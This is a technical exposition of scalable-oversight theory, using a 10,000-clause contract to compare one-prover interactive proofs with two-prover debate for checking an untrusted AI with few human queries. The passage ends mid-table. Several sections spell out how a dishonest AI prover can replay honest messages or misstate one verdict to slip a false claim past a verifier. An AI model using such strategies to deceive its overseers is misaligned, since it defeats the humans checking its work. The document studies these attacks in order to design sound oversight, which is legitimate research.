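# Competing provers: verifying long work with few human judgements

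## The problem: checking long work that depends on human judgement

Scalable oversight is the study of how people can check an AI system's work when checking all of it would take too much time or skill. One branch borrows from complexity theory, the part of computer science that measures how much time, memory or communication a problem needs. Its researchers study how little a checker can look at and still reach the right verdict when whoever did the work may be lying.

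*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) motivates its theory with the example of a language model drafting a long legal contract. A misplaced comma can cost millions, and only human judgement can settle whether a passage is right. Suppose the contract has 10,000 clauses, and a lawyer needs five minutes to read each one and answer yes or no to the question "is this clause acceptable?". Reading them all would take more than 800 hours, or about five months of full-time work. If the purpose is to train the model, those five months produce a single training label. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) reuse the example in *How to Avoid Debate* and call this expense unreasonable.

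The example treats clauses as independent, but in a real contract a definition in clause 3 can create a problem in clause 900. The theory can accommodate this because a question to the lawyer may include other passages, provided the whole question stays short enough to answer in one go.

### Two tasks on one contract

Task 1 is to decide whether every clause is acceptable. Task 2 is to decide whether the number of unacceptable clauses is even. Clients would have no need for the answer to Task 2, but the task is useful for testing methods of checking.

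In Task 1, one bad clause is enough to prove that the answer is no (the lawyer only has to read clause 4,312 and reject it), but no single clause can prove that the answer is yes. Random sampling is unreliable when only one of the 10,000 clauses is bad, as with the misplaced comma worth millions. A sample of 100 clauses misses the bad one 99 times out of 100, and the lawyer would have to read 9,500 clauses to catch it with 95% probability. Sampling does work when bad clauses are plentiful. If 500 of the 10,000 are bad, a sample of 100 misses all of them less than once in a hundred tries.

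Neither answer to Task 2 is easy to verify. If the lawyer's view of any one clause changes, the answer flips, so a person who has confirmed 9,999 judgements still cannot rule out either answer. *The Random Oracle Hypothesis is False* (Chang, Chor and colleagues, 1992) uses an odd-or-even question of this kind to prove a limit on what one prover can show, and then strengthens the result with a "for every" question that resembles Task 1.

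### Who takes part, and what counts as a cost

The *prover* is a capable but untrusted party that argues for an answer. In this example, it is the AI model that drafted the contract and now claims that every clause is fine. The *verifier* has little time or computing power and decides which answer to accept. An *oracle* is a source that answers questions without showing how it reaches its answers, which here is the lawyer. A *human query* is one question the verifier asks the lawyer.

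The verifier is like a clerk with a rulebook, who can read short messages, do sums and send a clause to the lawyer, but makes no legal judgements. In practice one person may do both jobs. Theorists separate them so that they can count the lawyer's answers, which are the expensive part.

The provers may consult the oracle too, but their questions aren't counted, because only the verifier's questions take up a real lawyer's time. A model trained on a great deal of human writing can often predict what a lawyer would say, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat a prover's question to the oracle as such a prediction. This favours the provers, since it assumes that their predictions are right. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) instead counts every bit that the verifier reads, including bits of the provers' messages.

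A *transcript* is the full step-by-step record of a computation, including every answer from the oracle. For Task 2 the natural computation is to go through the contract in order and keep track of whether the count of bad clauses so far is even or odd. Its transcript might begin like this:

| Clause | Lawyer's answer | Unacceptable clauses so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | acceptable | even |
| 2 | unacceptable | odd |
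| 3 | acceptable | odd |
| 4 | unacceptable | even |

Let *u*ᵢ be 1 if the lawyer rejects clause *i* and 0 otherwise. The last column follows the rule *p*ᵢ = *p*ᵢ₋₁ + *u*ᵢ (mod 2), starting from *p*₀ = 0, and the answer to Task 2 is "even" exactly when *p*₁₀,₀₀₀ = 0. Anyone can check a row using the row above it and one human query. If every row passes this check, the final answer is right, so a transcript that ends in a false answer has at least one false row. The difficulty is finding that row without checking all 10,000.

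A good protocol, or set of rules for the exchange, has two properties. *Completeness* means that the verifier accepts true claims with at least a stated probability when the prover follows the rules. *Soundness* means that the verifier rejects false claims with at least a stated probability, whatever a lying prover does. A clerk who accepts every contract has perfect completeness and no soundness, and one who rejects every contract has the reverse. A clerk who sends all 10,000 clauses to the lawyer has both, but needs 10,000 human queries. The open question is whether a cleverer clerk could achieve both with ten queries, or even one.

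The stated probabilities are often modest. Chang and colleagues require the verifier to accept a true claim with probability above 2/3 and a false one with probability below 1/3. This is enough because the parties can repeat the exchange and take the majority verdict, making the chance of error as small as they like. Some protocols are sound against a liar with unlimited computing power, while others are sound only against liars who must finish in a reasonable time. Cryptographers usually call this weaker kind an *argument* rather than a *proof*.

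When two provers oppose each other, the definitions change slightly. Brown-Cohen and colleagues require that whichever prover defends the true answer can win with the stated probability against any opponent. The honest prover must be able to do this with a reasonable amount of work, while the dishonest one may use unlimited computation.

### Why human judgement is a black box

Computer scientists have known since the early 1990s how a weak verifier can check a very powerful prover. Their best methods require a mathematical definition of the task, such as the code of a program. Nobody has such a definition for the contract. The lawyer can say whether clause 4,312 is acceptable, and can perhaps give reasons, but cannot write a formula that gives the right verdict for every possible clause.

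A lawyer's brain is a physical system, so it presumably computes something. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a companion essay to the 2023 paper, treats human judgement as a computation like any other. But nobody has the code for that computation, so we can't apply a method that needs the code.

A second objection matters more in practice. Developers already train neural networks to imitate human ratings, and a neural network does have a formula. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) lists several cryptographic systems that prove what output a given network produced. But such a proof would establish only that the network imitating the lawyer approved the contract, and the client cares whether the real lawyer would approve it.

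The same black-box model also applies to sources other than lawyers. Chiesa and colleagues apply it to a physician's assessment of medical records and to a laboratory test on a drug molecule, and Chen and colleagues apply it to a database as large as the web. In each case, a computation can only send the source a question and receive an answer. Formally, the source is an oracle, which is a function from strings of some fixed length to {0, 1}, and a machine that writes down a question receives the answer in one step.

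This model makes the large assumption that the judge's answers define what is correct. If the lawyer would approve a ruinous clause, then in the model that clause is acceptable, and a protocol that reports it as acceptable has worked perfectly. At best, a protocol with this kind of guarantee gives the verdict the lawyer would have reached by answering all 10,000 questions.

This gap is serious for some work. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* that AI safety research is full of tasks that lack clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. In *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, the UK's AI Security Institute treats such errors as a separate problem and proposes a remedy that assumes the judge errs on at most a small fraction of questions. A reader of that post asked how anyone would measure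 the fraction, given that many of the questions have no known right answer. The simplest version of the model also assumes that the lawyer gives the same answer whenever the same clause comes up, which real lawyers do not always do.

### The complexity classes

The theorems about provers and verifiers group problems into classes by the resources needed to solve them or check their answers. P contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. NP contains the problems whose yes answers have proofs that a computer can check in polynomial time, and co-NP contains the problems whose no answers have such proofs. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs. NEXP contains the problems whose yes answers have proofs, possibly exponentially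 long, that a computer can check in exponential time.

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) compare the lower complexity classes to levels of human supervision. P corresponds to questions a person can answer unaided, and NP to questions where a person can judge an answer once someone else explains it. PSPACE corresponds to the level they hoped a person could reach by judging two opponents who argue over many rounds. They offered this as an analogy and did not expect real AI systems to solve every problem in PSPACE.

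How hard the two tasks are depends on what counts as the input. If the input is the contract's full text, both are easy in the formal sense, because anyone who can ask the lawyer 10,000 questions can solve them in polynomial time. Suppose instead that a short template generated the clauses and nobody ever wrote them out, so that the input is only about as long as a clause number, which takes 14 binary digits. The contract is exponentially long relative to that input, and both tasks look much harder. Task 1 is then a co-NP problem, since a single clause number is enough to prove that the answer is no. Task 2 is a PSPACE problem, since solving it only requires remembering the current clause number and whether the count is even or odd.

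The older theorems use this second measure, while newer work on *doubly-efficient* protocols uses the first. In that work, the honest prover runs in polynomial time and the verifier does far less work than the prover, and the problem is just that 10,000 human queries are too many.

### What it means to relativize

A result relativizes if it stays true when all parties can consult the same oracle, whatever the oracle is. *Affine Relativization* describes the truth of such a result as "insensitive to broadening the definition of computer" to allow access to an oracle.

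PSPACE contains every NP problem, and this result relativizes. A computer can solve an NP problem in little memory by trying all possible proofs one after another and reusing the same space each time. The argument still works if checking a proof includes asking a lawyer a question.

The most famous theorem about interactive proofs, however, can fail when the prover and verifier have access to an oracle. Adi Shamir, building on work by Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan, proved that one prover can convince a polynomial-time verifier of any true claim in PSPACE. The theorem is written IP = PSPACE, where IP is the class of problems with such a proof. Fortnow, in *The Role of Relativization in Complexity Theory*, calls it "honestly a nonrelativizing theorem" and traces the failure to the algebra in its proof, which an arbitrary oracle does not support.

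Complexity theorists first used oracles to learn which proof techniques could not settle questions about ordinary computers. Fortnow warned against drawing conclusions about ordinary computers from results about random oracles, whose answers are independent coin flips. Here the oracle is human judgement, which is part of the problem itself, so a theorem that fails when an oracle is present does not directly help with the contract. Chen and colleagues quote a rule of thumb from the AI Security Institute's alignment team that an interactive proof result must relativize to be relevant to AI safety.

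The rule is sensible, but it is easy to read too much into it. A random oracle has no pattern, while a lawyer who rejects an indemnity clause on page 10 will probably reject a matching one on page 400. A theorem that no one-prover method works for a random oracle therefore leaves open whether one could work for this particular lawyer. Such a method would have to exploit some regularity in the lawyer's answers or in the task, and somebody would have to justify relying on that regularity. A protocol that relativizes doesn't need any.

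### The claim, and the evidence that bears on it

The claim to examine has two halves. One untrusted prover cannot in general be checked with few human queries; two competing provers can.

Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2024) proved in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* that for some computations with a random oracle, a verifier facing one prover must make about as many queries as the computation does. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proved that with two competing provers and fixed judgements, the number of human queries need not grow with the length of the work.

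The first half holds in general, but it has exceptions. Chen and colleagues showed that one prover is enough when the computation is *robust*, meaning that its output survives a small fraction of wrong oracle answers, or when the oracle has a particular algebraic structure. Task 2 is as far from robust as a computation can be. Chiesa and colleagues add another exception, where the oracle digitally signs each answer so that a prover cannot forge any. For the contract, signatures save the clerk's time more than the lawyer's, because the prover still needs 10,000 signed answers from someone.

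The second half requires one of the two provers to be honest, which Chiesa and colleagues call a strong assumption. Irving, Christiano and Amodei described the hope behind it, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and said that whether this holds in a given setting is an empirical question.

So proofs alone cannot settle the claim. They establish what follows if the provers are able enough, one of them is honest, and the judge's answers deserve to count as correct. Experiments with human and AI judges test whether real participants come close to meeting these conditions. For instance, *Confirmation Bias*, by Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, examines how the biases of human evaluators lead to systematic errors in oversight. A third body of evidence comes from systems already in operation, where one party posts the result of a long computation and others can dispute it. Their judges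 are usually programs, so these systems provide little evidence about lawyers, but they do show how opponents behave when winning and losing have real consequences.

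## Proofs that one untrusted prover is not enough

One untrusted prover would be enough for both tasks if a short logical formula stated which clauses of the contract are unacceptable. A clause number takes 14 binary digits, so the formula would have 14 true-or-false variables, and each setting of them that makes the formula true would correspond to one unacceptable clause. (Numbers above 10,000 name no clause, and the formula can treat them as acceptable.) The prover could convince the clerk of the exact number of unacceptable clauses in 14 rounds of messages, without the clerk going through the clauses. That count would answer both tasks, since Task 1 asks whether it is zero and Task 2 asks whether it is even.

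### How a clerk can check a count

Lund, Fortnow and colleagues introduced the technique in *Algebraic Methods for Interactive Proof Systems* (1992). They first used it on the permanent of an *N* × *N* matrix, which is a sum of *N*! terms. Other researchers then adapted it to formulas, where it is easier to follow.

The parties first turn logic into arithmetic. They write 1 for true and 0 for false and replace each logical operation with a polynomial. In the course notes *Lesson 11*, "not *a*" becomes 1 − *a*, "*a* and *b*" becomes *ab*, and "*a* or *b*" becomes 1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*).

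Take a tiny contract with four clauses, numbered 00, 01, 10 and 11, and suppose that clause *xy* is unacceptable exactly when "*x* or *y*" is true. The polynomial is

*P*(*x*, *y*) = 1 − (1 − *x*)(1 − *y*) = *x* + *y* − *xy*.

At the four clause numbers, *P* equals 0, 1, 1 and 1, so there are 3 bad clauses. *P* also has values at points that are not clause numbers, such as (37, 5), and the protocol depends on these extra values. To keep the numbers small, both parties do all their arithmetic modulo a prime, say 101, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 101. The numbers 0 to 100 with this arithmetic form a *finite field*, where the usual rules of algebra still hold.

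An honest prover claims that the count is 3 and backs this up with a polynomial in *x* alone, obtained by adding up over *y*:

*g*(*x*) = *P*(*x*, 0) + *P*(*x*, 1) = *x* + 1.

The clerk checks that *g*(0) + *g*(1) = 1 + 2 = 3. Suppose the prover lies and claims a count of 4, which would also change the answer to Task 2 from odd to even. The true *g* no longer passes the check, so the prover must send a different polynomial whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 4, such as the constant 2.

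The clerk cannot yet see that this is false, but picks a random number between 0 and 100, say 37, and asks the prover to defend the claim at that number. The prover is now committed to *P*(37, 0) + *P*(37, 1) = 2, when the true sum is 38. It must next send a polynomial whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 2, so it sends the constant 1. The clerk picks another random number, say 5, and computes *P*(37, 5) without help: 37 + 5 − 185 = −143, which is 59 modulo 101. The prover's polynomial gave 1, so the clerk rejects.

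| Round | True polynomial | Liar's polynomial | Random point | True value | Liar's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *x* + 1 | 2 | *x* = 37 | 38 | 2 |
| 2 | 37 − 36*y* | 1 | *y* = 5 | 59 | 1 |

The liar could have escaped by luck, because the polynomials in each round are straight lines, and two different lines can meet in one point. If the clerk picks that point, the false claim becomes true and the liar is safe from then on. This happens with probability at most 1 in 101 per round, or less than 2% over the two rounds, and a larger prime makes it as small as the clerk likes. In general, two different polynomials of degree at most *d* agree on at most *d* points, so a random point from a field of size *p* fails to distinguish them with probability at most *d*/*p*. The Schwartz–Zippel lemma extends this to polynomials in several variables. With 14 variables the exchange takes 14 rounds,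 and the clerk still evaluates *P* only once, at the end.

Shamir (1992), in *IP = PSPACE*, extended the method to every problem in PSPACE. These problems can be written as formulas with alternating quantifiers, such as "for every *x*₁ there is an *x*₂ such that for every *x*₃ …". *Lecture Notes 22* replaces "for every" with a product over the values 0 and 1, and "there is" with a sum. Each product can double the degree of the polynomial, so after many quantifiers the prover could no longer write it down. Shamir added dummy variables to keep the degree low, as Lund and colleagues describe.

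### Where the method breaks

The method fails when the lawyer is brought back, because the formula for the four clauses then includes the lawyer's verdict on clause *xy*. The rounds go ahead as before until the last step, when the clerk must work out the polynomial's value at (37, 5). The clerk can't do this, because it requires the lawyer's verdict on a clause (37, 5) that doesn't exist.

One can try to give the lawyer's verdicts a value there. Write *u*₀₀, *u*₀₁, *u*₁₀ and *u*₁₁ for the four verdicts, with 1 for unacceptable. Exactly one polynomial agrees with all four and has degree at most 1 in each variable. Its value at (37, 5), modulo 101, is

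43*u*₀₀ + 22*u*₀₁ + 54*u*₁₀ + 84*u*₁₁.

For the formula "*x* or *y*" this gives 22 + 54 + 84 = 160, which is 59 again. But none of the four weights is zero, so the clerk needs all four verdicts to compute the value. In the full contract the clerk would need all 10,000, unless one of the random numbers was 0 or 1. The prover could supply the value, but the clerk would then have to check a new claim about a sum of 10,000 judgements. After checking that claim by the same method, the clerk would need another such value at another random point.

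Fortnow proved that this missing value is the only obstacle. If the oracle also answers questions about its polynomial extension, one prover can again handle everything in PSPACE. Some databases and mathematical functions could be set up to answer such questions, and one of the special cases where a single prover suffices relies on this. Human judges can't answer them, because the extension includes points that don't correspond to anything a person could judge, such as a clause in a contract.

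### A lower bound for every one-prover method

For Task 2, a short argument applies to every possible protocol with one prover, including any that use a cleverer technique than the one that failed. This argument is the core of the proof by Chang and colleagues, and it uses no polynomials.

Let *T* be the number of judgements. Suppose the clerk makes at most *q* human queries, accepts every true claim with probability at least 2/3, and accepts every false claim with probability at most 1/3. The clerk may toss coins, exchange any number of messages with the prover, and choose each query based on everything that came before.

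Take a contract with an even number of bad clauses. The honest prover claims "even", and the clerk accepts with probability at least 2/3. For each clause *i*, let *Q*ᵢ be the probability that the clerk asks the lawyer about clause *i* at some point in this exchange. Since the clerk never asks more than *q* questions,

*Q*₁ + *Q*₂ + … + *Q*_T ≤ *q*,

and the average of the *Q*ᵢ is at most *q*/*T*.

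Now pick one clause at random and reverse the lawyer's verdict on it, leaving all the others as they were. The number of bad clauses becomes odd, so the claim "even" is false. A cheating prover can still make it by replaying the honest strategy for the old verdicts. Whenever that strategy depends on the reversed verdict, the cheat uses the old one. The clerk receives exactly the same messages as before and gets exactly the same answers from the lawyer, except in the runs where the clerk asks about the reversed clause. For a random clause, the chance of that is at most *q*/*T*. There is therefore at least one clause for which

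Pr[clerk accepts the false claim] ≥ 2/3 − *q*/*T*.

Under the guarantee, this probability is at most 1/3, so *q* ≥ *T*/3. For 10,000 clauses, the clerk needs at least 3,334 human queries, which take about 278 hours of the lawyer's time at five minutes each. A clerk who makes only ten queries will accept some false claims more than 66% of the time.

By the same steps, if the clerk accepts true claims with probability at least *c* and false ones with probability at most *s*, then *q* ≥ (*c* − *s*)*T*. A clerk who must always accept true claims and accept false ones at most a third of the time therefore needs 6,667 queries. Spot checks achieve exactly this number, so no other interaction with one prover can give the same guarantee with fewer queries. The prover writes down all 10,000 verdicts, the clerk checks that they add up to the claimed answer, and the lawyer rechecks 6,667 of them at random.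 A list that leads to the wrong answer contains at least one false verdict, which the clerk finds with probability at least 6,667/10,000.

The size of the gap between *c* and *s* matters a great deal. Chang and colleagues also proved that one prover can handle all of PSPACE with any oracle if the clerk need only accept true claims with probability above 1/2 and false ones with probability below 1/2, by however small a margin. Their protocol repeatedly cuts the transcript in half. For Task 2, the prover states whether the count of bad clauses is even or odd halfway through the contract. If the final answer is false, at least one half of the transcript must contain an error. The clerk tosses a coin to choose a half, asks the same question about the middle of that half, and repeats this until one row is left, which takes one human query to check.

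After 14 coin tosses, the clerk has followed the error all the way down with probability at least 1 in 16,384. This separates false claims from true ones, but the difference is too small to be useful in practice. To catch a lie with probability 2/3, the clerk would need about 18,000 repetitions and would on average ask the lawyer more questions than the contract has clauses. The weakness is in choosing halves by coin toss, since an opponent who knew where the error was could choose the half containing it every time.

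### The same argument on Task 1

In Task 1, a prover can show that the contract has a bad clause by naming it. If the prover claims that every clause is acceptable, however, the replay argument applies again. When the verdict on one clause of a fully acceptable contract is reversed, a cheating prover can still send the same messages it would have sent for the original contract. The clerk again needs at least 3,334 queries. With 100 queries, the clerk asks about the one bad clause at most 1% of the time on average, the same rate as random sampling with no prover, so the prover's help makes no difference here.

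Both versions of the argument assume that reversing any one verdict gives another possible set of verdicts. This is often false for a real lawyer, who tends to give similar clauses similar verdicts. The argument still applies to the clauses whose verdicts the clerk cannot predict. If the clerk already knows the verdict on all but *m* clauses, and any combination of verdicts on those *m* is possible, the same calculation gives *q* ≥ *m*/3. With 600 such clauses, the clerk needs at least 200 human queries. This is far fewer than 3,334, but the minimum still grows in proportion to the number of clauses that call for real judgement.

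The argument also requires that changing one verdict can change the right answer. If the answer stays the same when a small fraction of verdicts change, the cheating prover's claim would still be true after the reversal. Chen and colleagues use this to avoid the bound for robust computations.

### What the published theorems prove

The published results are limits on whole complexity classes, and they differ in which oracles they cover and what the prover may do.

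Sipser and Fortnow (1988) gave the first such proof in *Are there interactive protocols for co-NP languages?*, constructing an oracle relative to which some co-NP problem has no interactive proof with a single prover. They also conjectured that some co-NP problems have no interactive proof even without an oracle. Lund and colleagues disproved this a few years later by giving every co-NP problem an interactive proof. To their knowledge, this was the first result to hold despite a published oracle relative to which it fails. Their theorem and the 1988 oracle result are both correct because the new proof does not relativize.

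Fortnow, Rompel and Sipser, in *On the Power of Multi-Prover Interactive Protocols*, extended the limit to several provers who cooperate but cannot talk to each other, whom they compare to two suspects questioned by police in separate rooms. Without an oracle, separating the provers helps a great deal, and László Babai, Fortnow and Lund showed that they can then prove every claim in NEXP. With an oracle, the advantage can disappear. Fortnow and colleagues used a problem that is almost exactly Task 1, which is to decide whether the oracle says yes to every question of a given length. There are 2ⁿ questions of length *n*, but the verifier has time to ask only polynomially many. Some question therefore comes up in fewer than half of the verifier's possible runs, and the proof makes that question the only one to which the oracle says no. Separating the provers doesn't help because they can agree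 beforehand to answer as if the oracle said yes to everything. Their answers are then consistent with each other and, in Task 1, match the lawyer's verdicts on every clause but one.

A result about one specially constructed oracle might say little about other oracles. Chang and colleagues removed this doubt for random ones. They proved three statements that hold for *almost all* oracles, which means that they hold with probability 1 if independent coin flips decide the oracle's answers:

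- Some problems in PSPACE have no interactive proof with one prover.
- Some problems in co-NP have no interactive proof with one prover.
- Some problems in NEXP have no interactive proof with several cooperating provers.

The proof of the first statement applies the replay argument to Task 2 with 2ⁿ judgements. Once *n* is large enough, any given verifier gets the answer wrong for at least a third of the possible sets of verdicts. The verifier must succeed at every length, but its chance of succeeding at *k* widely spaced lengths is at most (2/3)ᵏ, which shrinks to zero as *k* grows. Since all verifiers can be listed one after another, the chance that any of them works is also zero.

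Task 1 would not work for the second statement, because if coin flips decided the lawyer's verdicts, about half of the clauses would be bad and the clerk would find one almost at once. Chang and colleagues instead divided some of the oracle's questions into 2^(n/2) blocks of *n*/2 questions each and asked whether every block contains at least one "no". A block contains only "yes" answers with probability 1 in 2^(n/2), so about 37% of random oracles have no such block, and about 37% have exactly one. These two cases are hard to tell apart for the same reason that a perfect contract is hard to tell from one with a single flaw.

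Fortnow's theorem on *probabilistically checkable proofs* concerns a different resource, the number of proof bits the verifier reads. By a famous result about ordinary computation, any proof of an NP claim can be rewritten so that a verifier need only read a constant number of its bits, chosen at random. Fortnow constructed an oracle for which this fails badly. For every fixed *k*, there is an NP problem that a verifier cannot check by reading only *nᵏ* bits of a proof. His example asks whether the oracle answers yes to any question of length *n*²ᵏ. An ordinary proof would name the question, but the question is too long for this verifier to read. This limit is mild for the contract, since the clerk can easily read a clause number. The theorem mainly shows that probabilistically checkable proofs, another way of checking a single prover, also depend on having no oracle.

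### Limiting the liar's computing power

Cryptographers often get around limits of this kind by assuming that a liar has only a reasonable amount of time. For ordinary computations, *succinct arguments* let a verifier check *t* steps of work in time that grows only like a power of log *t*, provided that the liar cannot carry out some infeasible calculation. An AI model also has limited computing power, so the same assumption might make a single prover enough here.

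In a paper presented at the Theory of Cryptography Conference in December 2025, Barbara and colleagues proved that for some computations that take *t* steps and query a random oracle, no argument system with one prover lets the verifier make a number of oracle queries that grows more slowly than *t*. The result covers interactive arguments as well as single messages, and it holds even if the verifier may reject a true claim a third of the time and accept a false one a third of the time. It also holds with no limit on the length of the messages or on how long the verifier computes. The only limited resource is the verifier's oracle queries, which correspond to the lawyer's time.

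The example is a set of odd-or-even questions like Task 2, side by side, with *t* oracle answers in total. The cheating prover works out the true results, picks one oracle answer, pretends it was the opposite, and then runs the honest prover's program on the altered answers. This takes at most *t* more queries and about *t* more steps than honest proving. Anyone who carries out the computation already makes *t* queries, so a limit on computing power that stopped the cheating prover would generally stop the honest one too.

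They also had to solve a problem that did not arise in the older proofs. A succinct argument may fail for a few unlucky oracles and still count as secure, so finding one oracle on which the cheat succeeds isn't enough. But reversing one randomly chosen answer of a random oracle produces another random oracle, so the cheat works on typical oracles. In terms of the contract, the liar can lie about any clause picked at random and does not need a document with some rare weakness.

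A companion theorem sets a minimum length for a single prover's messages. Some problems consist of finding a string of *t* bits for which the oracle gives the required answers to *t* questions. For these, the prover's messages must be about as long as the string, even if the verifier can make any polynomial number of queries. One prover therefore cannot compress such evidence, just as it cannot reduce the number of queries the verifier needs in the odd-or-even problem.

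These theorems describe what happens as *n* or *t* grows without limit, so on their own they don't give a number for a contract of 10,000 clauses, but the *T*/3 bound does. Barbara and colleagues show that this bound doesn't depend on the liar being unrealistically powerful.

### A rule of thumb for AI safety

Because of results like these, the AI Security Institute's alignment team proposed in 2025 that an interactive proof result must relativize to matter for AI safety, a rule of thumb that Chen and colleagues quote. A theorem that needs a formula for human judgement, or its value at the points of a finite field, cannot be used to check work that depends on that judgement. Debate between two competing provers meets this condition. Russell and Sundaram (1993), in *The Relativized Relationship between Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems, IP and PSPACE*, noted that a debate the verifier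 reads in full covers exactly the problems in PSPACE, whatever the oracle.

The team offered the rule as a heuristic, with several reservations. They did not define exactly what they meant by a "non-relativizing" result. Someone may also find a useful application that breaks the rule, which the team would welcome because methods that do not relativize are often more powerful. The rule is meant for messy tasks in which something like a person does the checking. When a program can check the answer, the older theorems apply in full. Chen and colleagues point to work on models that learn to prove their own answers correct. That work deals with computations that already have interactive proofs.

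The replay argument supports this modest form of the rule because it shows that no one-prover protocol can check tasks like these two with few human queries, however the judge answers.

A protocol can also pass the test and still be unsafe. Giving the verifier and the provers access to the same oracle models human judgement as a black box, but it leaves out the limits of the machines. The provers in these theorems can always get the oracle's answer. A real AI model may be unable to find the wrong step among 10,000, and a protocol that relies on it to do so can then fail even though its theorem relativizes.

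## Proofs that two competing provers are enough when judgements are fixed

The replay argument works because the clerk doesn't know which clause to ask about and can only catch a misstated verdict by searching for it. Suppose there is also a second prover, the opponent, who can predict the lawyer's verdicts too and wins if the clerk rejects the claim. The opponent knows the real verdict on the misstated clause, so its messages change when that verdict changes, and the replay no longer looks the same to the clerk. In Task 1, the opponent says "clause 4,312", the clerk sends that clause to the lawyer, and one human query settles the question. If every clause is acceptable, the lawyer will approve whichever one the opponent names.

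The clerk relies on the provers' opposed incentives rather than trusting either of them, since one gains by hiding a false step and the other by pointing to it. A dishonest opponent does no damage, because the clerk treats its message only as a suggestion about where to look.

Task 2 needs more than this, since no single clause shows that a count is odd when it should be even. The proofs below handle this task by making the first prover commit to intermediate results. They assume that judgements are fixed, meaning that the lawyer always gives the same answer about the same clause, so noisy judges need a different protocol.

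### The game between the provers

Prover A argues that the answer to a question *x* is yes, and prover B argues that it is no. Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat the verifier's rules as defining a game for each question. A's payoff is the probability that the verifier accepts, and B's payoff is 1 minus that probability. The payoffs always add up to 1, so whatever one prover gains, the other loses. This makes the game a *zero-sum game*, because subtracting ½ from each payoff makes them add up to 0.

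The *value* of the game is the highest probability of winning that A can guarantee against every possible opponent:

*v*(*x*) = max over A of min over B of Pr[verifier accepts].

A debate protocol has completeness *c* and soundness *s* if *v*(*x*) ≥ *c* whenever the true answer is yes and *v*(*x*) ≤ *s* whenever it is no. When judgements are fixed, the protocols below achieve *c* = 1 and *s* = 0, so the honest side can always force a win, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

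This is useful for training because it doesn't require a reward for honesty. Developers can train two models against each other and reward each one only for winning. If both end up playing as well as possible, the verifier's verdict is correct, because best play on both sides gives A exactly the value of the game. The definition doesn't require the models to report the lawyer's verdicts truthfully, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues let them use their predictions of those verdicts in any way that helps them win.

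The theorem shows that the honest side has an efficient winning strategy, but not that training will find it. Irving and colleagues listed that separately as a hope, along with the hope that training would then remain stable. They worried that agents might learn to be honest, forget how to defend against dishonesty, and then lose to it. The value of the game also does not determine the outcome of a debate in which B plays badly and overlooks a lie.

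Brown-Cohen and colleagues intend the human queries for training. Once the models are in use, A and B still debate, but nobody consults the lawyer, and the user accepts A's output unless B objects.

### Debate and PSPACE

Irving and colleagues based their original result on a verifier *H* that runs in polynomial time and reads the whole debate. They built up the power of debate one message at a time. If A may send one message *x* about a question *q*, the answer is yes when

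there is an *x* such that *H*(*q*, *x*) = 1,

and this covers NP. Now let B reply with a message *y*. A wins only if it has an *x* that survives every reply:

there is an *x* such that for every *y*, *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1.

Their everyday example is choosing where to go on holiday. A names a destination, and B wins by naming a better one. If the judge can compare two destinations, A can be sure of winning only by naming the best one, even though the judge never sees a full list.

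Each further message adds another "there is" or "for every". With a fixed number of messages, the problems debate can decide form one level of the *polynomial hierarchy*. If the number of messages may grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate can decide exactly the problems in PSPACE.

A computer with polynomial memory can work out who wins any such debate. It tries every first message, then every reply to each, and so on, running *H* at the end of each line of play. This may take exponential time, but the computer only has to store the current line and can reuse the same memory for the next.

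For the other direction, take a computation that uses polynomial memory and runs for 2ᵏ steps. A *configuration* is a snapshot of everything the machine needs in order to continue. The claim "configuration *c* leads to configuration *c*′ in 2ᵏ steps" is true exactly when

there is a middle configuration *m* such that, for each of the two halves (*c* to *m* and *m* to *c*′), the claimed start leads to the claimed end in 2ᵏ⁻¹ steps.

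This replaces a claim about 2ᵏ steps with a claim about half as many, preceded by a "there is" and a "for every". After *k* repetitions the claim concerns a single step, which *H* can check. In the game, A supplies each middle configuration and B chooses which half to examine next. *Rational Proofs with Multiple Provers* (2015) credits Chandra and Stockmeyer with showing that a game of perfect information, in which both players see every move, can settle any problem in PSPACE.

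Both directions of the argument still work when everyone can consult an oracle. If the single step that *H* checks is a question to the lawyer, *H* can ask the lawyer the same question, as long as it is short enough to read. No other part of the argument depends on the computation's internal steps.

Shamir's proof begins with the same kind of formula, but his verifier has no opponent to choose the "for every" values, so it chooses them at random. It picks from a large finite field because random choices between 0 and 1 would almost always miss the lie. The final question is therefore about a point such as (37, 5), on which the lawyer has no verdict. In a debate, B chooses instead, and can always pick the branch that contains the lie. That branch is half of an actual computation, so the final question is about a clause that exists.

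The PSPACE result has a serious practical weakness. To state the true middle configuration of a computation with 2¹⁰⁰ steps, an honest prover would have to run 2⁹⁹ of them. The doubly-efficient protocols avoid this by covering only computations that the honest prover can carry out.

### Halving the transcript

The first of these protocols is for a computation that takes *T* steps and uses an amount of memory *S*. For Task 2, a configuration consists of the current clause number and whether the count is even or odd, which takes 15 binary digits. The protocol runs as follows:

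1. A states how the computation ends. The disputed stretch is at first the whole computation.
2. A states the configuration halfway through the disputed stretch.
3. B names the half that it says is false.
4. That half becomes the new disputed stretch, and the provers return to step 2 until the stretch is one step long.
5. The verifier checks that step, using a human query if the step involves human judgement. A wins if the step is correct, and B wins if it is not.

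Anyone who implements this from the boxed specification in Brown-Cohen and colleagues' paper should correct step 4. In both the 2023 and 2024 versions, it continues the debate with the half that B did not dispute, but the proof requires continuing with the disputed half.

In an example contract with eight clauses, the lawyer would reject clauses 2, 4 and 5. The number of unacceptable clauses is 3, which is odd, but A claims it is even.

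| Round | Disputed clauses | A's claim about the count, before and after them | A's claim about the middle | B disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
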